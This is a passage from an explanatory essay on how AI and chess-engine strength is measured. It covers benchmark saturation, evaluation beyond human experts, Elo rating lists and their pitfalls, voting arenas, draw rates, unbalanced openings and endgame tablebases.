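*Bias Audits Detect Bias but Disagree on Ranking* (2026) applied the third check to tests of social bias. Adding six weaker models to ten leading ones made the results of most tools more consistent between two halves of the same test, because the leading models alone had been too similar for those tools to rank reliably. But the tools still produced different rankings from one another. Range restriction therefore explained the noise within each tool but not the differences between their rankings,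 which suggests that the tools measure different things.

### When the task is solved

Scores can bunch near the top without any of these faults, because the systems may have learned the task. This is why SVAMP, for example, no longer separates the best models. After Vendrow and colleagues cleaned the test, OpenAI's model o1 answered all 273 questions correctly at its highest setting. That result is compatible with a true success rate as low as 98.7%, but there is little reason to suspect a hidden weakness on problems of that kind.

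A high score isn't enough to establish this, however. Removing faulty questions from a test of what pronouns refer to eliminated only 10% of the models' errors, and the average model still failed 15 of the 195 remaining questions. Vendrow and colleagues also found that failures can cluster, so a model with a high average can still be unreliable on one type of question. The June 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet sometimes rounded up when a division had come out even, giving 738 buses where 737 was exactly right. On similar problems whose answer was a prime number, it did this 20% of the time.

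Even a system that completely solves a test has solved only the task in that test, which is usually a proxy for something broader. Deep Thought had almost mastered the short forced wins in *Win at Chess*, but a game against a world champion also required good moves in positions with no forced win. Kasparov beat it easily.

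## Rating systems against one another instead of against people

Games between chess programs need no answer key, so they can be used to rank programs that no grandmaster is able to grade. In *We Can't Always Measure Superhuman Capability*, David Manheim imagines testers in 1970 evaluating Mac Hack VI, a program that could win some tournaments but was no match for a grandmaster. They could ask grandmasters to grade its moves, or check whether it found the best move and avoided blunders. Manheim thinks this would have ranked programs well for decades. It would have stopped working by the late 1990s, because the moves that grandmasters chose were not always the ones that won games. Ten years later, every engine was better than the best people and human grades would have been meaningless, but throughout this period programs could still be ranked by playing them against each other.

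Some researchers really did use grandmasters' moves as an answer key, and Lang and Smith rejected the method in 1993 for much the same reason. But Manheim is mainly worried about other fields. His argument has six steps:

1. Testers usually judge a system by comparing its answers with those of human experts.
2. Once the system is better than the experts, a disagreement no longer shows that the system is wrong.
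3. Expert marks then can't show how far the system has passed the experts, and they may even fall as it improves.
4. Competition under fixed rules avoids this problem, and so does an outcome that anyone can check.
5. Many fields have neither.
6. In those fields, people probably won't know when a system becomes strongly superhuman.

How widely Manheim's argument applies depends largely on how many fields lack both competition and checkable outcomes. In mathematics, contests no longer separate the best people from the best AI systems, because both get perfect scores. But people can check a proof they could never have found, so Manheim expects them to notice when a system proves things that they cannot. His argument applies better to judging which theorems are worth proving, because no proof checker can do that.

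Medicine is harder. Suppose radiologists find 50 cancers in a thousand scans and miss 10 that are too faint for anyone to see. If their findings serve as the answer key, a system that flags all 60 is scored as raising 10 false alarms, while a system that flags only the 50 gets a perfect score. Checking a year later which patients turned out to have cancer would reverse the ranking, but Manheim doubts that anyone would bother. Even waiting doesn't help with treatments, because doctors would reject a prescription that looked wrong to them, and nobody would find out whether it worked.

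A randomised trial could settle the matter by randomly assigning patients to the system's treatment or the doctor's and comparing how many recovered. This would make treatment a competition with a checkable outcome. However, trials are slow, and doctors would have to agree to give treatments that they think are wrong. The obstacle in medicine is therefore often the expense and ethics of running a trial, rather than the lack of an outcome to check.

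A checkable outcome can have a ceiling too. Manheim notes that self-driving cars have fewer accidents than human drivers, but the cars also keep to the speed limit, so no one can tell from these accident rates whether they would still be safer at much higher speeds.

### How testers build a rating list

The Swedish Chess Computer Association, or SSDF, started its rating list in 1984. Members tested programs at home on their own computers, in matches of 20 games with two hours for 40 moves. By the end of 1994, 132 testers had played more than 40,000 games. They matched each program with varied opponents, including old ones, because programmers often prepared opening moves against their main competitors.

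The volunteers who run the Computer Chess Rating Lists (CCRL) set a limit of 15 minutes for 40 moves on a particular Intel processor. Testers with other computers run a benchmark and adjust the limit to match. Under an earlier version of the rules, a computer that took 55 seconds on the benchmark, where the reference machine took 48, would get 46 minutes instead of 40. CCRL also tries to isolate the engine by switching off its own opening library and giving both sides the same general one. SSDF let programs use their own libraries, so it rated the whole product.

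Software then finds the ratings that best fit all the results. Balduzzi and colleagues prove that, under the Elo formula, these are the ratings at which every player's predicted total score equals its actual total. Suppose A scores 60% against B, and B scores 60% against C. Each result corresponds to a gap of about 70.4 points, so A is about 141 points above C. The formula therefore predicts that A will score about 69% against C, even if they have never played each other.

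Each rating comes with a margin of error. In the mid-1990s SSDF listed the program Genius 3.0 at 2440, with a 95% chance that its true rating was between 2391 and 2494. Another program, Mephisto Polgar, had a rating of 2057 after 94 games, with a margin of 57 points either way. After 1,693 games its rating was 1973, with a margin of 17, so the early estimate was too high by more than its margin. SSDF accepted that about one program in twenty would have a true rating outside its margin.

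The opponents in a rating list serve the same purpose as the questions in a fixed test. Leaving draws aside, a game against an opponent 400 points weaker provides only a third as much information as a game against an equal. SSDF considered matches across larger gaps meaningless, and CCRL avoids them. As systems improve, a fixed test runs out of questions at the right difficulty, but each strong new engine added to a rating list gives the others a suitable opponent.

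The blitz list that CCRL (2026) computed in May covers 1,961,809 games among 2,782 programs. The leader, Stockfish 17.1, scored 62% against opponents rated on average only 76 points lower.

| Engine | Rating | Margin |
|---|---|---|
| Stockfish 17.1 | 3792 | ±10 |
| Torch v4 | 3785 | ±14 |
| Obsidian 16.0 | 3778 | ±13 |
| PlentyChess 6.0.2 | 3775 | ±13 |
| Berserk 20250606 | 3766 | ±14 |

CCRL puts the chance that Stockfish is stronger than Torch at 83%, which is not enough to be sure. But the list still separates the first engine, Stockfish, from the fifth, Berserk, because their rating ranges do not overlap. Separating them took thousands of games, partly because at least three-quarters of these engines' games were drawn.

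### The missing link to people

Manheim writes that ranking chess programs against one another showed that they became far better than the best grandmasters only about a decade after Deep Blue. That conclusion also requires games between programs and people, to place both on the same rating scale.

SSDF had several hundred such games, from serious tournaments, and used them to set the level of its list. It admitted that they became harder to arrange as programs improved. De Billoëz (2026), in *Real engine ELO*, asked a chess forum how engine ratings would compare with human ones. John Kominek, who measures engines as a hobby, responded with a record of SSDF's corrections. Between 1985 and 1989, SSDF lowered the whole list by a total of about 180 points. In 2000 it subtracted another 100 because the top programs' ratings were too high compared with people's.

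AI Impacts used the Swedish list to estimate that programs overtook people in 2006. An error in the list as large as the one corrected in 2000 would shift that date by about two years.

Other lists have the same difficulty. According to a post in the forum discussion *which is more realistic in human terms, ccrl or cegt*, CCRL rates engines about as strong as good amateurs perhaps 200 to 250 points higher than CEGT, another list. The writer had very little data from human games to judge which list was more realistic. Computer Chess Index (2026) tries to link its ratings to human ratings by taking engines it has already rated and running them as automated players on Lichess, but it still describes the two scales as not directly comparable.

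The best defence of engine ratings is that most users don't need them to be linked to human ratings. Someone who wants to know which of two engines is stronger can ignore the human scale, and an engine rated 700 points above the human champion would still be stronger if the link were off by 200 points. The link matters for dating when machines overtook people and for claims about how far ahead they are now.

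### Separate pools

De Billoëz had noticed that Stockfish 17.1 was rated almost 3800 on CCRL's blitz list and 3600 on its list for slower games, and concluded that at least one rating must be wrong. Kominek replied that the lists are unconnected pools, and that each can be accurate about the rating differences within it. Engines make more mistakes in fast games, so a stronger engine wins more often and the rating gaps widen. CCRL (2026) rates Stockfish 18 at 4103 in Chess960, a variant in which the pieces start in shuffled positions, but that rating can't be compared with either of the others.

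A rating depends on the opponents as much as on the time limit. In *The SSDF chess engine rating list, 2023-05* (2023), Lc0 0.29.0 leads with 3610, the first rating above 3600 in the list's history. On CCRL's 2026 blitz list, the same version is rated 3703 but shares 32nd place. It ran there with a different neural network on different hardware, and many of the engines above it are newer.

Even the gap between two engines can change from list to list. Posts in *Strategies for Testing with UHO Openings and Bullet Time Controls* (2025) show Stockfish leading Torch by 54 points on Stefan Pohl's list and by 14 on CCRL's. Chance alone is unlikely to explain the difference, although CCRL's error margins were 17 and 14 points. Pohl used openings that favour one side, a newer version of Torch and different rating software. Larry Kaufman (2023), in *CCRL question re bayeselo*, argues that CCRL's software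 also relies on an outdated setting for draws, which pushes the ratings closer together.

An experiment by Kominek shows how misleading ratings from a poorly connected pool can be. He had several versions of Stockfish play one another, searching up to about 262,000 positions per move. Above that limit, each version played only against itself, with one side searching more than the other. Versions 10 and 11 climbed past 4000, while the much stronger versions 12 to 15.1 levelled off at around 3600. Version 10 finished above version 11, but when Kominek later matched the two directly at 537 million positions per move, version 11 won 123 games, lost 50 and drew 475.

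The older versions had high ratings because they were good at punishing the mistakes of weaker copies of themselves. The margins of error did not show this, since they cover only chance variation in the games. Kominek's remedy is to play many matches between different versions at every level. When SSDF bought faster computers, it similarly matched them against the old ones. CCRL also advises readers to consult other lists.

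### Cycles

Elo ratings place all players on a single scale, but real results may not produce a consistent ranking. A may usually beat B, and B may beat C, while C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. The three then get equal ratings, and the formula gives each player a 50% chance in every match, even if the winner is certain.

Balduzzi and colleagues give a real example from Go involving the program Zen and two versions of AlphaGo, one using the value network, which predicts results, and the other using the policy network, which suggests moves.

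| Match | Actual win rate | Elo prediction | With extra numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo (value) against AlphaGo (policy) | 70% | 41% | 72% |
| AlphaGo (policy) against Zen | 100% | 67% | 98% |
| Zen against AlphaGo (value) | 60% | 42% | 55% |

Elo predicts the wrong favourite in two of the three matches. The last column comes from a method that gives each player two more numbers, *a* and *b*, to represent its style. For players *i* and *j*, the method adds *a*ᵢ*b*ⱼ − *b*ᵢ*a*ⱼ to the rating difference. Like a rating difference, this term changes sign when the players swap places, but unlike a rating difference, it can favour A over B, B over C and C over A.

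Adding numbers to a rating system nearly always improves its fit to known results, so predicting unknown results is a fairer test. In *On the Limitations of Elo*, Bertrand, Czarnecki and Gidel (2022) hid a fifth of the results in a range of games and found that a related method predicted them better than Elo on average.

Cycles also make ratings depend on who takes part. Balduzzi and colleagues imagine that A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each 99% of the time. Adding a second copy of C gives B another opponent it almost always beats and A another it almost always loses to. If every pair plays the same number of games, B's Elo rating is then about 180 points above A's, although A still beats B 99% of the time.

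Their solution, Nash averaging, first finds a mix of players that no other mix can beat on average, then scores everyone against it. In the example, each of the three players makes up a third of the mix. Two copies of C would share C's third, so adding a copy doesn't change the scores. They also applied the method to 54 Atari video games. Programs had appeared better than people on average, but under Nash averaging the human player tied with the best programs.

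Balduzzi and colleagues acknowledge that the method has weaknesses. A small change in the results can make the weights jump, and the quality of the mix is limited by the players available. If there are no cycles, the strongest player makes up the whole mix and the scores ignore every result against anyone else, which would be most of the games in a chess rating list.

How much this matters for chess depends on how common cycles are among strong players. In *Real World Games Look Like Spinning Tops*, Czarnecki, Gidel and colleagues (2020) propose that cycles are common at middling strength and rare among the best and worst players. They prove that Go contains a cycle of at least 2¹⁰⁰⁰ strategies, but the proof uses contrived players that signal their identities through their moves, after which one loses on purpose according to a prearranged table. They also tested more realistic players, generating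 about a thousand per game by varying how deeply programs searched. The results matched the predicted pattern in small board games, as did results from programs trained to play the video game StarCraft II.

*Measuring the Non-Transitivity in Chess* (Sanjaya, Wang and Yang, 2021) used human games from Lichess and an older server, and found the most cycles at ratings between 1300 and 1700 and few at the top. This fits the theory, but the method may have produced part of the pattern. Sanjaya and colleagues treated everyone within a narrow range of ratings as a single player and counted any average score above 50% as a win. Chance can easily decide the result between neighbouring groups, and groups in the middle have more close neighbours than those at either end. Where two groups had not played each other, the researchers used the Elo prediction, which cannot create a cycle on its own.

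Bertrand and colleagues looked instead at individual strong players on Lichess and found no sign of cycles among pairs who had met more than 80 times. StarCraft II looked less orderly, even for pairs with more than 200 games. Together these studies suggest that cycles are a minor problem in top-level chess. But the studies cover human players, and engines with different designs may have particular strengths against one another, as the Go programs did.

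Elo can also misrank players when there are no cycles. Suppose the first of three players beats each of the others 55% of the time, and the second beats the third 95% of the time. The first player averages 0.55 points per game and the second 0.70, so the second gets the higher rating despite usually losing to the first. That ranking is correct for a tournament among the three, where the second player would score more, but it gives the wrong favorite for a match between the top two.

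### When voters choose the winner

Chatbot Arena, a website for comparing language models, applies the same method to conversation. A user types a request, reads answers from two unnamed models and votes for the better one. *Active Evaluation of General Agents* (2026) cites it as a prominent use of Elo ratings outside games. As in chess, nobody has to write an answer key, and strong new models make the competition harder. But no rule determines the winner, so the result depends on the voter's judgement.

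This brings back the problem in Manheim's thought experiment. Suppose one model gives the better answer to 90% of requests. If voters always recognised the better answer, the model would lead its rival by 382 rating points. If they recognise it only a fifth of the time and otherwise vote at random, the model wins 58% of the votes and its lead shrinks to 56 points, although neither model has changed. If voters instead choose the more pleasing answer whenever they don't recognise the better one, and the rival's answer is more pleasing 70% of the time, the better model gets only 42% of the votes and falls behind.

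A chess engine's rating depends on the results of its games, whether or not anyone thinks its moves are good. In a voting arena, a model can gain rating points by writing in a style that voters like, and may gain nothing from being right about something they can't check. More votes would narrow the margin of error but wouldn't correct either distortion.

An Elo rating also depends on the mix of requests, because the formula doesn't include the task. In Game Arena, GPT-5.6 Sol is well ahead of Claude Opus 5 at chess and well behind it at checkers. A single rating for both games would depend on how many of each they had played. A rating from votes likewise depends on what users ask, so a model that is best at rare, difficult requests may get little credit for it.

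Developers can also influence ratings by choosing what to enter. Entering near-copies of a model makes rivals' ratings depend more on how they do against it. A developer who enters several versions and publicises only the best also benefits from chance. If ten equally good versions each have a rating with a standard error of 7 points, similar to the margins near the top of CCRL's blitz list, the highest rating will on average be about 11 points too high, which is more than the gap between Stockfish and Torch.

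*Evaluating Agents using Social Choice Theory* (2023) addresses some of the problems with Elo by using voting theory. The method treats each task as a ballot that ranks the systems, and a voting rule combines the ballots. In one example, system C beats both A and B on most tasks, yet Elo gives A and C the same rating. A voting rule that always elects a candidate who beats every other one-on-one would choose C. But such a rule changes only how testers combine judgements, which may themselves be wrong. Game Arena avoids human judges but tests only how well models play games.

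## Draws and the limit set by perfect play

Game results can rank chess engines only if some of the games have a winner. In the 2018–19 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship (TCEC), Stockfish won 10 of the 100 games against Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), lost 9 and drew the other 81, according to Chessdom, the chess news site that runs the event. Two equal engines that played 19 decisive games would typically finish about four wins apart by chance, so Stockfish's lead of one is practically no evidence that it was stronger.

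### Why stronger players draw more

Every chess position has a fixed result under perfect play, which is play that never worsens the result the position allows. Most inaccuracies leave that result unchanged, because a player can have a somewhat worse position and still hold the draw. If the starting position is a draw, a game has a winner only when one player makes a losing mistake and the opponent doesn't make an equally serious one in return.

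In a simple model, each player independently makes a losing mistake in a certain share of games, and a game is drawn if both players make one or neither does. If that share is 30% for both players, then 2 × 0.3 × 0.7, or 42%, of games have a winner. If it is 2%, about 4% of games do.

Rating gaps also shrink as error rates fall. In this model, the better player's expected score is 0.5 plus half the difference between the two error rates. A player who errs in 15% of games scores 57.5% against one who errs in 30%, a lead of about 53 rating points. A player who errs in 1% of games scores 50.5% against one who errs in 2%, a lead of only about 3.5 points, even though the better player errs half as often in both cases. The smaller lead also takes many more games to detect. The lead in wins reaches twice its typical chance variation after about 60 games at the higher error rates and about 1,200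 at the lower ones.

### Friedel's limit of 4000

The same arithmetic applies to a perfect opponent. Suppose a player draws 99 games against one and loses a single game. The perfect player has 50.5 points out of 100, so the rating gap is

400 × log₁₀(50.5/49.5) ≈ 3.5

With 10 losses and 90 draws, the gap would be 35 points, and with 50 losses and 50 draws, it would be 191. If the best engines very rarely lose to anyone, a perfect player would therefore be rated only slightly above them.

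Friedel (2026), in *Will Elo 4000 ever be exceeded?*, argues that Elo ratings in chess have a limit of about 4000. Friedel, a co-founder of ChessBase, thinks that chess is a draw and that a player who calculates deeply enough can always steer the game to one. No opponent of similar strength could then win, however fast its computer. Much of the article is a conversation in which ChatGPT tries to reconstruct this reasoning, and the article gives no calculation for the figure of 4000. One reader commented that around 2010 he had estimated a perfect player's rating at about 3800, by extrapolating how the draw rate in computer games rose with ratings and thinking time. He now thinks 3700 may be closer.

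CCRL's blitz list rates Stockfish 17.1 at 3792. A perfect player rated 4000, 208 points higher, would have to win about 54% of its games against Stockfish and draw the rest. A perfect player rated 3800, only 8 points higher, would have to win about 2%. Stockfish's many draws against rival engines can't show which rating is closer to the truth, because engines may overlook the same things and so fail to punish one another's mistakes.

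Nobody has proved that chess is a draw with perfect play. Exact results exist only for positions with few pieces, in databases called tablebases. The main evidence for a draw is that wins become rarer as play improves, as one would expect if the starting position is drawn. Comparison with other games doesn't help much, because checkers is a draw with best play but the first player can force a win in Connect Four.

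If White had a forced win that today's engines can't find, those engines would still draw most of their games with one another, but a perfect player would win every game as White. Even if it only drew as Black, it would score 75%, a lead of 191 Elo points, and any wins as Black would increase that lead. Another of Friedel's readers pointed out that even if perfect play from the usual starting position leads to a draw, White or Black could have a forced win from some of the shuffled positions in Chess960.

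Even if chess is a draw, playing perfectly doesn't determine a player's rating. A perfect player never loses from a drawn position, but how often it wins depends on its opponents' mistakes. It could choose at random among the moves that keep the draw, and so draw with many weaker opponents. Another perfect player could choose the moves that those opponents were most likely to answer wrongly, and it would win more games and have a higher rating.

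The limit also depends on the rating list. Stockfish 18 is already above Friedel's limit on CCRL's Chess960 list, but it was rated only about 3032 in a hobby tournament reported by Kovaci in *Stockfish vs Reckless (TCEC Season 29 Replay)*. A limit of 4000 therefore means little unless it refers to a particular list. Friedel's point is still sound if chess is a draw, because within one pool no engine can be rated much higher than engines that almost never lose.

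### Openings that favour one side

Since engines rarely lose from balanced positions, testers began starting games from unbalanced openings, which are prescribed lines that give one side, usually White, a clear advantage. The most useful openings lead to positions close to the border between a draw and a win, because a game gives the most information when its outcome is in doubt. In these positions, a small inaccuracy by Black may lose the game, and one by White may allow a draw.

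To keep the contest fair, the engines play each opening twice, with colours reversed, and the two games form a game pair. If one engine wins as White and draws as Black, it wins the pair 1½–½. If both win as White, the pair ends 1–1.

The developers of Stockfish had a strong reason to adopt this method. They test each proposed change by matching the changed version against the current one, and a good change may add only one or two Elo points. With 90% draws, it takes about 48,000 games for a one-point improvement to produce a lead twice its typical chance variation. In August 2021 they switched to a collection of unbalanced openings by the tester Stefan Pohl. In *New unbalanced openings are used in the SF-Framework* (2021), Pohl expected the draw rate to fall from around 90% to around 50%.

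Pohl used to build openings artificially, for example by preventing Black from castling kingside, but he found that many people did not regard the result as real chess. His newer collections contain only moves that people have played. For the 2024 edition, described in *Unbalanced Human Openings 2024*, he took games between players rated at least 2200 and cut them off after six or eight moves by each side. He removed duplicate positions and positions missing either queen, and sorted the rest by an engine's evaluation.

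Pohl tested his openings by having Stockfish 16 play 1,000 games against Torch 1 with each set. The table shows one balanced set, the unbalanced set used in Stockfish's tests, and a set that gives White an even larger advantage.

| Openings | Stockfish's wins, draws and losses | Draws | Rating gap | Signal-to-noise ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced | 64, 916, 20 | 91.6% | 15 | 4.9 |
| Unbalanced | 375, 470, 155 | 47.0% | 78 | 10.0 |
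| Larger advantage | 430, 329, 241 | 32.9% | 67 | 7.5 |

The last column divides Stockfish's lead in wins by the typical chance variation in that lead, treating the games as independent. With balanced openings, Stockfish won 44 more games than it lost. The variance of this lead is the number of decisive games minus the squared lead divided by the total number of games, which is 84 − 44²/1,000, or about 82.1. The chance variation is the square root of this, about 9.06, so the ratio is 44/9.06, or about 4.9. With unbalanced openings, the lead grows to 220 but the chance variation only to about 21.9, so the ratio is 10.0.

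This ratio grows with the square root of the number of games, so doubling it takes four times as many games. About 235 games from the unbalanced set would therefore be as informative as 1,000 from the balanced one. The saving may be smaller in practice. Compared with another balanced set, where Stockfish won 78 games and lost 11 for a ratio of 7.3, the unbalanced set would need about half as many games.

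More decisive games do not always make a test better. In Pohl's longer tests, of 3,000 games each, the draw rate fell from 55.1% with the mildest set of openings to 35.2% with the most unbalanced. Stockfish won 281 more games with the unbalanced set but lost 316 more, so the extra decisive games did not help show which engine was stronger. Many probably came from openings so favourable to White that either engine could win with the white pieces.

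Scoring by pairs removes some of this noise, because two wins by White from the same opening cancel out. Pohl's totals don't show how the games were paired. In the best case, where Stockfish won the other game of the pair each time it lost, the three ratios in the table would be about 7.0, 19.8 and 17.4. Unbalanced openings would then save even more games than the simpler calculation suggests, but the larger advantage would still be worse than the moderate one.

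Pohl advises testers to keep the draw rate between about 45% and 60%. As engines improve and draw more often, testers can move to an opening set with a larger advantage for one side. But strong human players seldom reach such unbalanced positions that early, and his sets of eight-move lines shrink from 19,303 at the mildest level to 7,869 at the most unbalanced.

This adjustment can't work forever either. Two perfect players would each win as White from a won position and draw from a drawn one, so every pair of games would be tied. *UHO Draw Death?* (Kappe, 2022) reports signs of this in a blitz event, where some openings were so bad that one side was lost two or three moves after the prescribed line ended. In one pair, Stockfish and the engine Seer each won with White from the same opening.

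PavelChess, in *UHO openings contain many too imbalanced positions*, matched two copies of Stockfish from 500 openings and let one search twice as many positions per move. The favoured copy won 416 games, drew 462 and lost 122. PavelChess concluded that about a quarter of the openings were so unbalanced that even the favoured copy couldn't win the pair of games. This conclusion is too strong, because a single loss doesn't show that a position is lost whatever the defender plays. The openings also separated the two copies easily overall. Still, pairs that remain tied despite such a large advantage are unlikely to reveal an improvement of one point. A developer replied that the team was monitoring the openings and might filter some out, but saw no urgent need to replace them.

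### The same skill or a different one

Pohl used the same two engines in every test, yet the gap between them rose from 15 points to 78. Neither number is the true gap, because the choice of openings affects which skills are tested. Balanced openings mainly test whether an engine can create winning chances where there are few, while unbalanced ones put more weight on turning an advantage into a win and on defending a bad position. An engine also gets no credit for avoiding bad positions when its opening moves are prescribed.

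Stockfish's developers expected the new, unbalanced openings to favour patches that do well in sharp positions, and acknowledged that they couldn't predict where this different "evolutionary pressure" would lead. They also thought that an immediate comparison of balanced and unbalanced openings might be biased, because they had selected Stockfish's existing features using balanced ones. They proposed using the unbalanced set for a few months and then repeating the comparison. Pohl thought that favouring strength in sharp positions was not a bad thing.

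The change seems reasonable for choosing between two versions of an engine. The rules of chess still decide who wins, the positions come from human games, and both engines play both sides. The new ratings are less suitable for estimating how much stronger one engine would be in ordinary games. A good check would be to rank a dozen engines with each kind of opening, using enough games to make both rankings reliable. If the order changed substantially, the two tests would be measuring partly different skills.

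### Recent TCEC finals

TCEC finals also use prescribed openings. *Season 27 superfinal statistics* (2025) reports that Jeroen Noomen chose the openings for that final and that both games in each pair used the same one. The table shows Stockfish's results in six finals of 100 games.

| Season | Opponent | Won | Drawn | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 (2018–19) | Leela | 10 | 81 | 9 |
| 20 (2020–21) | Leela | 14 | 78 | 8 |
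| 23 (2022) | Leela | 27 | 63 | 10 |
| 25 (2023) | Leela | 27 | 50 | 23 |
| 28 (2025) | Leela | 36 | 43 | 21 |
| 29 (2026) | Reckless | 41 | 36 | 23 |

The fall in draws is probably due to the choice of openings rather than weaker play. Chessdom's season 28 report, *Stockfish dominates TCEC Superfinal, wins the title for the 18th time*, describes each season's Stockfish as clearly stronger than the last and the new hardware as far more powerful. Both changes should have produced more draws.

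Counting pairs can show a clearer difference than counting games. In the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal, Stockfish beat KomodoDragon with 28 wins, 63 draws and 9 losses. Chessdom's *Stockfish wins the TCEC Season 22 Superfinal by 19 points* reports that Stockfish lost no opening pair, so it must have won the other game of the pair each of the nine times it lost.

Stockfish won the season 29 final 59–41. Chessdom's *Stockfish with a solid lead at the TCEC Superfinal halfway mark* lists the first 50 games, which make up 25 pairs. In 11 pairs each engine won once, and in 5 both games were draws. Stockfish won 8 of the remaining pairs and Reckless won 1. The signal-to-noise ratio is about 1.3 if the games are treated as independent and 2.6 if the pairs are treated as the units. White won 29 of the 31 decisive games, and Black won the other two, both from the same gambit. The opening evidently had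 a large effect on who won each game.

Results can also depend on things other than chess strength. In season 28, Leela ran out of time in a drawn position, probably because of a software fault, according to *Season 28 superfinal games 91-100, season summary* (2025). Stockfish therefore won both games of that pair, which had not happened in a final for a long time. The organisers restarted the season 29 final after viewers noticed that Reckless was running at about half its earlier speed. Chessdom attributes the slowdown to a newer version of the compiler, the software that turns source code into a program.

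Reckless had reached the final in place of Leela, as Chessdom's *Reckless breaks a duopoly in a historic computer chess shake-up* reports, but that doesn't settle which is stronger. *TCEC S29 Superfinal* (Uski, 2026) reports that Leela scored 50% against Stockfish in the division that decided the finalists. In the same discussion, Uri Blass disregarded the division because it had so few games and compared the finals instead. He found that Leela had scored between 41.5 and 48 points in its six most recent finals, always more than Reckless's 41. That isn't enough to show that Leela is stronger, since the openings and the version of Stockfish changed between seasons.

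### Correspondence chess

Draws are an even greater problem in correspondence chess, where players have days for each move and may use engines. Edwards (2023), in *Artificial intelligence and correspondence chess*, recalls that Hans Berliner won the fifth world championship with 12 more wins than losses. Edwards won the 32nd with two more, and one of his wins came from a clerical error. He reports that strong events now regularly end without a win. When he checked his own older games with modern engines, he found serious mistakes in almost all of them.

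Changing the starting position has not always been enough to prevent ties. Seven players contested a Chess960 final run by the International Correspondence Chess Federation (ICCF) from August 2022 to June 2026. KSzGK's *70th ICCF Jubilee Chess 960 World Cup (server) final* (2026) reports that the usual tie-breaks were insufficient, so the organisers had to add one that favoured the lower-rated player.

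The ICCF has also revised its ratings. Most rating systems treat a draw as half a win and half a loss, whoever the players are. *Rating formulae for ICCF system 2025* (2025) describes a method that estimates separate probabilities for a win, a draw and a loss, with draws more likely between strong players. The method also records how uncertain each rating is, so a result against a player with few rated games has less effect. It interprets draws better, but it can't reveal much about players who draw nearly all their games.

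Another correspondence event adopted TCEC's remedy of starting games from unbalanced openings. Harvey Williamson, one of its players, wrote in Uski's *ICCF tries to value draws* (2025) that he expected 99% of the games to have a winner. If he is right, the side favoured by the opening may win almost every time. Players who met twice with colours reversed would then usually win one game each, and the event would be little better at finding the strongest player than one full of draws.

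Venceslav Rutar, a retired Slovenian physicist, proposes to keep ordinary openings and score draws differently. ChessBase's *Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland to play match with unique scoring system* (2024) quotes his view that the problem is how people score draws. A win earns 5 points and a loss none. According to ChessBase India, the tournament director counts the pieces left on the board after a draw. The player with more material gets 3 points and the opponent 1, and if neither is ahead, each gets 2. Before Rutar, the grandmaster Arno Nickel had called for new scoring in correspondence chess in an open letter because so many games were drawn, according to ChessBase's *How many points should you get for a draw?* (2015).

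An ICCF tournament began testing Rutar's system on 15 November 2025. *Not all draws are the same* (Nickel, 2025) describes the trial, in which 13 strong players play 78 games and Rutar's points break ties. Nickel notes that about 98% of games in many correspondence tournaments are drawn. The trial is meant to test whether the points can separate tied players and whether they change how people play. The organisers do not appear to have published any results by late November 2026.

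An earlier test provides little evidence. The grandmasters Surya Ganguly and Sam Shankland played eight fast online games under the system in September 2024, and Ganguly won 26–11. *Surya Ganguly wins the Venceslav Rutar Scoring System match against Sam Shankland* (Ratnaparkhi, 2024) credits Ganguly with five wins, but a 26–11 score over eight games fits four wins, three equal draws and one loss. No draw was worth 3–1, and Ganguly would have won comfortably under ordinary scoring too, so the match did not test the new distinction between draws.

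Readers of Nickel's article objected, among other things, that having more material does not always mean having the better position, and that players would stop making sacrifices. The scoring supports the worry about sacrifices. Suppose a player can give up a pawn for a chance *w* of winning, and will otherwise draw a pawn down. Under ordinary scoring, the attempt cannot lower the player's score below that of an equal draw. Under Rutar's, it averages 5*w* + (1 − *w*) points, which exceeds the 2 points for an equal draw only if *w* is above 25%. That is a lot to expect where about 98% of games are draws. In the trial the points only break ties, so players still have more reason to try for a win than this calculation implies.

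Another reader feared that a player might claim a favoured draw just before losing the extra piece. Rutar replied that the tournament would not allow such claims, so the opponent could play on and win the piece back. He also expected White to avoid lifeless openings, because the new scoring makes the first move more valuable and makes an equal draw a success for Black.

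## Finding faults in play that people cannot grade

If a game starts from a drawn position and Black loses, Black must have made a losing mistake, but the result doesn't show which move it was. Similarly, a rating predicts how often an engine will win but doesn't identify what it still does badly. To find a superhuman engine's individual mistakes, testers need something other than the result or a human expert's opinion.

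### Tablebases

For positions with few pieces, moves can be checked against the exact results in a tablebase. A program builds the table backwards from the end of the game. It lists every position with a particular set of pieces and marks the checkmates. Next it marks the positions where a player can give checkmate at once, then those where every move allows the opponent to do so, and continues in this way until it finds no more wins or losses. The remaining positions are draws. Many tablebases also record the number of moves to mate, so a second program can verify the whole table by checking that each entry agrees with the entries one move later.

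*7-piece Syzygy tablebases are complete*, a Lichess post by revoof, credits Bojun Guo and Ronald de Man with the first free seven-piece tablebase, finished in 2018. The tablebase covers about 424 trillion chess positions. An eight-piece tablebase would have to cover about 90 times as many, and nobody had completed one by 2026. A game starts with 32 pieces, so tablebases can't judge most of it.

Tablebases overturned some long-held beliefs about endgames. In 1851 Josef Kling and Bernhard Horwitz proposed that a lone knight could hold a draw against two bishops by setting up a fortress, a defensive position that the stronger side can't break into. Tablebases showed that the bishops generally win, although it can take 78 moves. Under the fifty-move rule, a player can claim a draw after fifty moves by each side without a capture or pawn move. In 1988 FIDE extended the limit to 75 moves for six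 kinds of endgame because tablebases had revealed wins that needed more moves, but it restored the old limit in 1992. Composers of chess problems had long thought that a queen and bishop could not beat two rooks. Tablebases proved otherwise, and nearly all the problems that relied on this belief turned out to be faulty.

The same tables can grade engines. A move is a mistake if it turns a win into a draw or a loss, or a draw into a loss. *On the Road to Perfection?* (Haque, Wei and Müller, 2021) used this standard to count Leela's errors in endgames with three and four pieces, both for its neural network alone and the full program with search. An ordinary engine can't provide such a standard. *Assessing Human Error Against a Benchmark of Perfection* (2016), which used tablebases to study human mistakes, points out that engines mostly don't guarantee that their moves are good.

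However, strong engines have the least room to improve in endgames with few pieces, and connecting a modern engine to a tablebase improves its results only slightly. A tablebase's win, draw or loss verdicts also don't rank moves that lead to the same result. The computer scientist Søren Riis (2006) adds in *Computer analysis of world champions* that the best drawing move in practice depends on the opponent.

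### Consistency checks

Nobody knows the correct evaluation of most positions, but people may know that two positions must have the same one. If White and Black swap places and everything else is mirrored to match, the player to move has the same chances as before. An engine that evaluates the two positions differently must be wrong about at least one of them.

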